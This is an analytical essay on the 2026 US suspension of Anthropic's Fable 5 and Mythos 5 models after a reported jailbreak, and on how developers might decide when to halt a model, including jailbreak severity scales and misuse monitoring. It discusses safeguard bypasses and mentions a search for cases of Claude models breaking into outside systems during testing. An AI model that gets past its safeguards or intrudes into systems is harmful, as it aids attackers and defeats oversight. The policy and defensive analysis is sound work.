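Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. The government's reasons appear in officials' remarks to reporters, Lutnick's later letters and testimony to Congress. There are several, and the jailbreak is the best known.

Officials believed the jailbreak gave users access to dangerous cyber abilities. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, and felt it had "proof".

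Officials were also worried about the model behind the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed Mythos. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first get its own defences ready. This helps explain why officials were unmoved when Anthropic pointed out that weaker models could produce the same results. If someone had found one way past the safeguards, officials could reasonably fear that someone else would find another and use it to reach abilities that no weaker model had.

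Suspected Chinese access to Mythos was another reason for the export limits, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The Washington Post reported a related dispute over Project Glasswing, according to Herrera and Nolan. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

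Finally, officials objected to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

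In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He testified that it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When a committee member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and argued that the law did not require them to.

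The government has never published the evaluation, the NSA's assessment of Amazon's findings or any evidence of Chinese access. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the government could have published a short finding on how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do while revealing very little. Without that finding, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of a grave danger or had overestimated a small one.

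### Anthropic's defence

Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its product was safe. On the day of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Before the launch, government testers in the United States and Britain, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company also argued that if narrow jailbreaks justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

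The most important evidence is a comparison with other models, published when the controls ended. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Anthropic also tested whether eight other models, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single piece of code that exploited a flaw, and all eight could. If these results are right, the published examples gave an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere, and halting Fable 5 took nothing away from that attacker.

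The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a skilled attacker might obtain more with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the cyber abilities unique to Mythos, but applying it to flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find would give better evidence.

Some outside opinion supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to what the report contained. Moussouris thought the researchers had asked for help that defenders ordinarily need. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. That is evidence of caution, though strict filters can still have gaps.

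According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The conclusion is striking because CAISI is part of the department that issued the order and is where Kessler placed the government's assessments. But the public account of it comes from Anthropic, and it does not quite contradict the order, because even the strongest safeguards ever built could be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

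The published evidence favors Anthropic's side of the argument about the jailbreak. It does not settle the broader disagreement over whether Anthropic should have put a model with Mythos's abilities on general release, behind safeguards it expected people to break eventually.

### What the suspension cost

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it. Customers could still use older Claude models instead. The reports describe many kinds of loss but give figures for almost none of them.

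Cloud companies that resell Claude also had to withdraw the models, and Anthropic restored its own services before theirs. Uncertainty may have been the larger problem for business customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to plan for models disappearing without notice, perhaps by using open models they control or by avoiding the newest models. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and the consultancy EisnerAmper reported a dip in the private trading price of its shares.

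The effects spread beyond Anthropic. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that foreign customers would conclude they should not build their future on American AI.

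Security professionals made the most organised protest. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. About 100 people had signed by 15 June (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*), and nearly 150 by the next day (Axios, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). They argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, since other leading models had the same weakness. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders should assume attackers already have frontier models or ones almost as powerful. In that case, only defenders, who follow the rules, would lose their tools.

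The signatories were well placed to judge what defenders need, though several ran or worked for security companies with a commercial interest in access. Their argument is more persuasive for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Fable 5 passed many cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout, so defenders who used Fable 5 for such work often lost little. Mythos 5 had no such filter on its users' defensive work. By early June about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and after two weeks Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to only some of them.

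Other critics, including the AI researcher David Krueger and Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thought the suspension should have lasted far longer. A longer halt would be hard to justify by the reported jailbreak alone, because Anthropic had a repair within weeks, but it is easier to justify if the model itself was the hazard. On that view, a new filter doesn't remove the danger, since attackers will keep looking for another way in, and the model should stay off until society can withstand its misuse. The official who wanted Fable 5 locked down until the government had hardened its systems made a limited version of the same argument.

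### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within two days of the order, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with any known method. In later talks, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he found that the work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place. Organisations on an attached list could use the model again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that the list covered about 100 organisations.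 Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first, while Fable 5 remained barred. This order made some sense because the government could examine each of the 100 named organisations with access to Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone and depended on its filters to stop misuse.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Mythos 5 stayed restricted to trusted partners, as it had been before the order.

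The technical fix was a new safety classifier, trained in close cooperation with the government. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still reveal something, though not enough detail to help an attacker. This figure covers one known technique and does not measure resistance to new ones. The classifier also wrongly flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

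Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It will give designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
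- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary common standard.

These partly continued existing work, since Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. The company also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, began setting up a team to watch for reports day and night, and later published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

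Reporters could not establish what satisfied the government, but comparing the reported reasons for the halt with what had changed by 1 July offers some clues.

| Reported reason for the halt | What would have answered it | What had publicly changed by 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak of Fable 5 | A repair to the safeguards | A new classifier that blocks the reported technique |
| Mythos-level abilities on general release before government systems were ready | Hardened systems, or a longer halt | The same model was back on general release; officials had given no public account of the hardening |
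| Suspected Chinese access to Mythos | Closer checks on who uses it | The government had approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic's handling of the warning | A reliable process for the next one | Promises on testing and information sharing |

The public terms address the worry about the model's abilities least. Fable 5 returned with the same underlying model, and Anthropic still expected people to find new jailbreaks. Officials may have decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, the hardening may have gone quickly, or the worry may have been overstated in June.

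### Whether the halt was justified

The reported jailbreak was a weak reason to suspend the models. Amazon's researchers had disclosed it to Anthropic, no reports described an attack that used it, and the researchers' examples gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Keeping the models running for another day or two would probably have added little harm. This judgement could change if the five other companies that called officials had found the same bypass independently, since that would mean it was easier to discover than a single private report suggests. It could also change if the government's unpublished evidence shows that the technique could do much more than it did in Amazon's examples.

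Anthropic might have avoided the order by sending every request to look for software flaws to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier. This would have annoyed many programmers but affected far fewer people than a worldwide halt. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix the bypass, the refusal was a mistake, even if Amodei was right about the severity. The company ended up fixing it anyway. But if officials simply demanded both models offline within 90 minutes, as the Anthropic source recalled, they never offered Anthropic the option of fixing the bypass instead.

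The order was also too broad. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and relied on Anthropic's choice of customers. If the government suspected a customer, it could have asked Anthropic to remove them, as it apparently had before. The list that Lutnick approved on 26 June shows that a narrower order was workable. A similar list on 12 June, with the same exemption for foreign employees, would have let many defenders keep using Mythos 5 during those two weeks while Fable 5 stayed off.

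Short notice is justified when attackers are already using a flaw, or when a warning would prompt a rush to exploit it. Neither seems to have applied here. A few days might have been enough for Anthropic to restrict the affected requests, or to start checking the nationality of its largest customers' staff. Because the deadline was immediate, its only lawful option was to stop serving everyone. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, called the government's approach "very ad hoc" in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The lack of published conditions for the models' return supports that description, and it left customers unable to tell whether the halt would last days or months.

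As a response to the jailbreak, the suspension was probably a false alarm. An absence of attacks would not confirm this, because a necessary halt could also have prevented them. The quarrel between Anthropic and the administration makes it even harder to generalise from the case. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection with the June order, but officials might have treated another developer's jailbreak differently. The modest losses of Fable 5's ordinary users are also a poor guide to the harm a halt would cause once hospitals, banks and software companies had built a year's work on a model.

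## What should set off a halt

A developer that receives a report of a security failure seldom knows at first how serious the failure is. In the Fable 5 case, officials and Anthropic disagreed about this. Because waiting for certainty means missing some real emergencies, and halting on every report makes the service unreliable, the developer has to decide how probable a serious failure must be before it halts the model. It also has to decide what kind of observation should trigger a halt.

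### How probable the danger must be

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the reported failure is serious
- h, the harm that each further day of service adds if it is
- e, the share of that harm a halt would prevent
- c, the cost of halting for a day, including users' losses as well as the developer's revenue

If the model keeps running, the expected harm is p × h per day. A halt reduces this to p × (1 − e) × h but costs c. Halting is therefore better than continuing when p × e × h exceeds c, that is, when p exceeds c ÷ (e × h).

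Suppose a halt costs $20 million a day and a serious failure does $500 million of harm a day. If a halt would prevent 40 per cent of the harm, it saves $200 million a day when the failure is real, so the developer should halt once p, the probability that the failure is real, passes 0.10. Suppose instead that most attackers could switch to another model, and a halt would prevent only 10 per cent of the harm. The saving drops to $50 million a day and the threshold rises to 0.40. If a halt would prevent less than 4 per cent of the harm, it would cost more than it saved even if the failure were certain. A developer is in roughly this position after a thief has copied its weights.

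The formula compares halting with doing nothing, but a developer usually has other options. Suppose that blocking one subject would cost $2 million a day and prevent 30 per cent of the harm. The block is worthwhile if p is above about 0.013. A full halt would prevent another 10 per cent of the harm, or $50 million, for an extra $18 million, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.36. Between those two probabilities, the developer should block the subject and leave the model running, even though a halt would be better than doing nothing over most of that range.

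All these numbers are hard to estimate, and some people will object to putting a dollar value on deaths or breaches of privacy. The calculation is still useful with rough estimates. If engineers think p is between 0.2 and 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1, they can stop arguing about p. The developer also has to count other people's losses, both from keeping the model running and from halting it. It will halt too rarely if the only harm it counts is its own legal liability, and too often if it ignores what its customers lose during an outage.

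### Why a justified halt will often be a false alarm

Most reports of security failures are not serious, so even an accurate test can flag more false alarms than serious failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer receives 1,000 reports and 10 are serious. Its test catches 95 per cent of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average, the test flags 9.5 serious reports and 49.5 others, so only about 16 per cent of flagged reports are serious.

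A probability of 16 per cent is still above the 10 per cent threshold in the first example. If the developer halted for a day after each of the 59 flags, the halts would cost $1.18 billion and prevent $1.9 billion of harm, although about five in six would be false alarms. With the 40 per cent threshold, the same halts would prevent only $475 million of harm, less than they would cost. A halt that proves unnecessary may therefore have been the right decision, and a developer can't judge its trigger by counting false alarms alone.

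The result depends heavily on the share of reports that are serious. If only one report in 1,000 were serious, a report flagged by the same test would have a less than 2 per cent chance of being serious, too low for a halt in either example. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the report, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the probability would rise from 16 to about 78 per cent. It would rise much less if both tests tended to make the same mistakes.

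Real monitoring systems have to find rarer events than this. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during testing. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, and the search ended with four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic already knew about all four. It had deliberately made the scan broad, and could do so because a flag led only to another check.

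Monitoring of live conversations has the same difficulty. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after answering. On Fable 5 it flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 flags, so no developer could halt a model over one flagged conversation. A sudden rise in the number of flags, or a cluster of conversations using the same technique, would be better evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

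### Waiting a day for better evidence

Suppose engineers need one day to establish whether a report is right, and can investigate equally well with the model on or off. If the developer can lift a halt as soon as it has the answer, halting now and waiting differ only in what happens during that day, which the original formula already covers. Waiting therefore has no special advantage, even though the engineers will know more the next day. With p at 16 per cent and a threshold of 10 per cent, the developer should halt first and investigate afterwards.

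Waiting becomes more attractive if halting has a fixed cost that a quick return to service does not undo. Customers may move to a competitor after the first hour, or a long computation may have to start again. A developer that waits pays this cost only if the failure proves serious. In the example, halting on the first day has an expected net benefit of about $12 million. If the fixed cost is more than about $14.5 million, it outweighs that benefit, and the developer should keep the model running while it investigates.

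However, the harm may grow while the developer waits. A developer can reasonably take a day to consider a jailbreak that one researcher has reported privately, but may have only an hour or two if the jailbreak is posted on a popular forum. During that hour or two, it should restrict the affected topics if doing so has any chance of working.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer that halts a model by mistake can usually switch it back on the next day, but it can't undo some of the harms a running model can cause, such as explaining to an attacker how to make a pathogen. The estimate of h should therefore include all the future damage that another day of service makes possible, even if the attack comes a year later.

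*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) breaks irreversibility into a series of questions: whether anyone can contain the damage, whether the people responsible can regain control of the system, whether they can then restore it to its earlier technical state, and whether society can return to how it was before. A stolen password is easy to replace, but the damage from a leaked medical record can't be contained, because strangers who have read it can't be made to forget it.

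Expected value already gives catastrophes a good deal of weight. Suppose that on each day of a serious failure there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. This adds $1 billion a day to h, which lowers the threshold in the first example from 10 to about 3.3 per cent. A developer could go further and count each dollar of catastrophic loss twice, which would lower the threshold to 2 per cent.

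The risk of a large disaster deserves extra weight for three reasons. Survivors may never make up the loss, whereas a company can recover from many days of poor revenue. A developer also can't lose more than it owns, so its financial interest gives it too little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Finally, there is usually no data about events that have never happened, which makes a low estimate of the risk easy to defend.

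The objection is that a small change in an invented probability can produce almost any answer. If someone puts the daily chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the threshold drops below half a per cent even without the extra weight. In the example, one report in 100 is serious, which is above that threshold, so the developer would have to halt for every report before testing it. This would soon make the model useless to hospitals and security teams, whose losses could also be grave. The extra weight is reasonable when someone can describe how this particular failure might lead to a catastrophe and offer evidence for the steps. Without that, a developer should investigate the possibility urgently but not treat it as a reason to halt.

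### Four kinds of trigger

A threshold for p is of little use until someone can observe evidence about p. This is easiest for markets, because exchanges can measure a share index and halt trading when it falls by a set amount. AI developers could measure some quantities too, such as how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, tested this on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

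A developer could promise to act whenever the cost of jailbreaking its model fell below a set figure, but that cost doesn't measure the damage a jailbreak could do. A $300 jailbreak of a weak model may be harmless, while a hostile government may think it well worth paying $100,000 to jailbreak a model with exceptional abilities. Testers also estimate this cost only from time to time, not continuously.

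Recalls depend on a finding. US law requires a carmaker to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines, sorts recalls into three classes:

- Class I: a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death
- Class II: possible harm that is temporary or medically reversible, or only a remote chance of serious harm
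- Class III: harm to health is unlikely

These definitions combine probability with severity, as p and h do, but they do not include the cost of withdrawing the product. The FDA usually assigns the class after a company has decided on a recall, and the class then affects how far the recall extends and how closely the agency monitors it.

A finding of this kind could work for AI models only if it required more than a flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a 2026 proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Even a rule limited to universal jailbreaks would trigger often. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington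 think tank. Someone would have to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, and developers, researchers and officials can disagree about that for weeks.

A developer could also halt a model only after harm has occurred. Confirmed attacks are the most convincing evidence, and a trigger based on them would produce few false alarms. It would also miss many attacks, because the developer often cannot see what users do with an answer after they leave the service. Gomez and colleagues criticise incident-reporting laws on these grounds. They read California's SB 53 as treating the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, and the EU's AI Act as mostly requiring harm before a serious incident must be reported. These laws govern reporting, not halts, but a halt based on the same evidence would come even later than the report.

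Severity scores are meant to help developers act before harm occurs without relying entirely on unstructured judgement. An assessor scores several features of a flaw and combines them into one level. Software companies have long rated vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and after the June suspension Anthropic proposed a similar system for jailbreaks.

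### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 2 July 2026, the day after Fable 5 returned. It developed the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing so that companies and governments could discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. The scale covers only help with cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that unlocked help with a biological weapon would need a different scale.

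An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports the number of points for each axis in *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026).

| Axis | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0–4 | Existing tools or weaker models can already do as much | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
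| Breadth | 0–2 | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across several kinds of task, such as finding flaws and writing malware |
| Ease of weaponisation | 0–2 | Takes a lot of skilled work to turn into an attack | A single prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | 0–2 | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

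Capability gain is worth the most points. If a jailbreak scores zero on it, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is. The score also depends on the quality of the output. If a model produces 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can pick out the three real ones, the gain is smaller because the attacker still needs expertise.

Capability gain measures how much the output would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and is highest when it would help even an expert. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models an attacker needs. A jailbreak that gives an expert hacker something new but takes hours of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

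The total, from 0 to 10, gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so the difference between levels 3 and 4 is much larger than that between 1 and 2. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A standard database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

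Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the points understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced one exceptionally dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The developer may not have a fix available soon. Or the jailbreak may be much worse when combined with another that has not been fixed.

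Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a vast number of Java programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, the jailbreak would rate CJS-4 if an ordinary user found the flaw by chance. It would rate CJS-2 if a security expert needed elaborate prompts, since the expert supplied much of the skill. Today it would rate CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Although the model does the same thing in each case, the rating depends on the tools attackers already have and the skill the jailbreak demands.

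### Whether the scale says when to halt

The draft does not specify a response for any severity level. A developer or official who rates a jailbreak CJS-4 (critical) still has to decide whether to switch the model off, block a topic or retrain a classifier overnight.

The scale mostly measures h in the threshold formula. Capability gain and breadth indicate how much damage an attacker could do, and the other two axes indicate how soon many attackers could do it. Because capability gain depends on what other tools offer, the scale also covers part of e. An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from the jailbreak, so a halt would not set them back. The scale leaves out the losses a halt would cause and the assessor's confidence in the score. It accounts for the availability of a narrower measure only in that the lack of a near-term repair is a reason to raise the level.

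Two critical jailbreaks can call for different responses. If a public prompt works across many tasks but always contains the same odd string of characters, engineers may be able to block it within an hour. If another works just as widely but takes a new form each time, they may have to halt the model.

Adding the points together creates another problem. A jailbreak that gives experts an extraordinary new ability, but is narrow, hard to use and known to one trusted researcher, scores 4 out of 10. One that gives attackers only a slight advantage, but is broad, easy to use and public, scores 7. This ranking makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but less sense for someone worried about catastrophe, who would want to know about the extraordinary ability at once. The assessor's power to raise a level can correct this if the assessor uses it.

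The scale would make a poor automatic trigger for a halt. If a government required a halt at CJS-4, assessors could use their judgement to move a borderline jailbreak into the halting range but never out of it. That suits a warning system, where an exaggerated level wastes some staff time, but an unnecessary halt would be far more disruptive.

A score also depends on what the assessor examines. 新智元 concludes that the June jailbreak would have rated CJS-0, because weaker models could reproduce its results, and that Fable 5 did not need to go offline. This is the outlet's own inference, and it holds for the results that Amazon's researchers obtained. An assessor who considered what a better attacker could obtain with the same technique might give a higher score, so officials and Anthropic could have used the same scale in June and still disagreed.

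The moving baseline also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the scores of other companies' jailbreaks. An easy jailbreak of one model makes its abilities available to attackers, so they gain less capability from jailbreaking a similar model made by someone else. The lower score is correct for deciding whether to halt a single model, since the halt would achieve less. It is worrying across the industry, though, because if several comparable models were open to the same misuse, each developer could rate its own jailbreak as informational.

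### Criticism and rival scales

Resilient Cyber makes the most useful criticism, which draws on the history of CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of software flaws. Security teams spent years repairing flaws in order of score, even though a score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Teams that use it can get the same protection with about an eighth of the repair work.

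The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. For jailbreaks, Resilient Cyber recommends considering what the model can reach and do. The same prompt may jailbreak both a customer-service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's live systems, with very different results. The essay's author helped found a competing scoring project, AIVSS, run by the software-security organisation OWASP, but the comparison with CVSS is sound whichever scale is adopted.

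Evidence of use is probably the most important of these additions when deciding whether to halt a model. A developer that can see several accounts already using a jailbreak for attacks has a much stronger reason to act than one that has only a high score.

CNAS proposed its own four axes in June, a few days before Anthropic's draft. Three cover how many subjects a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, covers whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out on its own. The CJS scale has no equivalent. Depth is worth adding because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do much of an attacker's work.

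CNAS also proposes stronger and faster responses as the risk rises. In increasing order of strength, these are fixing the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, checking users' identities, and cutting off public access. The proposal sets no thresholds between these steps, so it makes a halt the strongest response without settling when a government should use it. CAISI and the National Security Agency would do the assessment, reproducing each jailbreak and trying it on other companies' models. That procedure might have done more than any score to narrow the disagreement in June.

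Another score is reasonable for ranking discoveries across the industry but can mislead a developer deciding on a halt. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI systems, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40 per cent of the score depends on how many developers and models the technique affects, and the rest depends on its flexibility across subjects and the danger of the output. A jailbreak that affected one developer in five and one model in ten could score no more than 6.65, however dangerous it was. Yet a jailbreak confined to a uniquely capable model may be the best candidate for a halt, because halting a single model achieves least when the jailbreak works on everyone's models.

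It also matters who scores the severity. 新智元 points out that Anthropic would benefit from a definition of severity that it wrote itself. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to outside researchers who report jailbreaks but dispute the severity, which they have an incentive to play down. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so the account is first-hand but comes from one side of the argument.

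In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026). These factors overlap with Anthropic's. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to choose a convenient definition, but companies with models to protect would still have written it.

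### Criteria for escalating an incident

A developer needs a way to get a report to the people who can order a halt. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention. The criteria cover more than security failures and lead to an alert or coordination between countries rather than a halt, but developers could adapt much of the design.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
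|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? |
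| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Has permanent damage in one country affected others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems share? |

The third criterion is the most relevant here because it does not require proof of harm. It follows the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify acting this early when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its eventual effects. A developer that catches its model helping someone with a weapon is often in that position, because it can see the conversation but not what happens in the laboratory.

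The criterion would still be a bad trigger for a halt, because an incident can deserve the chief executive's immediate attention without justifying one. Leaked weights, for example, belong on the list because many people need to know about them quickly, but switching off the developer's servers seldom recovers the copy.

The fourth criterion covers failures that look minor individually. When users of the chatbot Grok were making sexual deepfakes, it generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. An assessor looking at each image separately might never have called the incident severe. Jailbreaks can also add up if attackers chain several narrow ones to complete an attack. The EU's digital resilience rules already require financial firms to combine incidents with the same root cause.

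When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. A state's AI-assisted espionage campaign led to immediate escalation. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they class as a near miss, led to no action. The exercise reveals gaps in the criteria, but ten hand-picked cases can't show how often the criteria would miss a real emergency.

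The paper also suggests how to set a trigger for harm that never entirely stops. Banks expect some fraud every day, so they watch for losses above an agreed tolerance. A developer can likewise expect a steady level of minor jailbreaks and attempted misuse, so the useful signal is an abnormal change in their number or severity. This kind of trigger would suit flags from a monitoring system, which are nearly useless individually.

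### What developers have committed to

Developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage severe risks. METR, the evaluation group that introduced the idea in 2023, lists twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their wording generally leaves the company free to decide when to withdraw a model already in use.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. The frameworks did not make clear who would make the final decision or who had a veto. Risk thresholds often relied on words such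 as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

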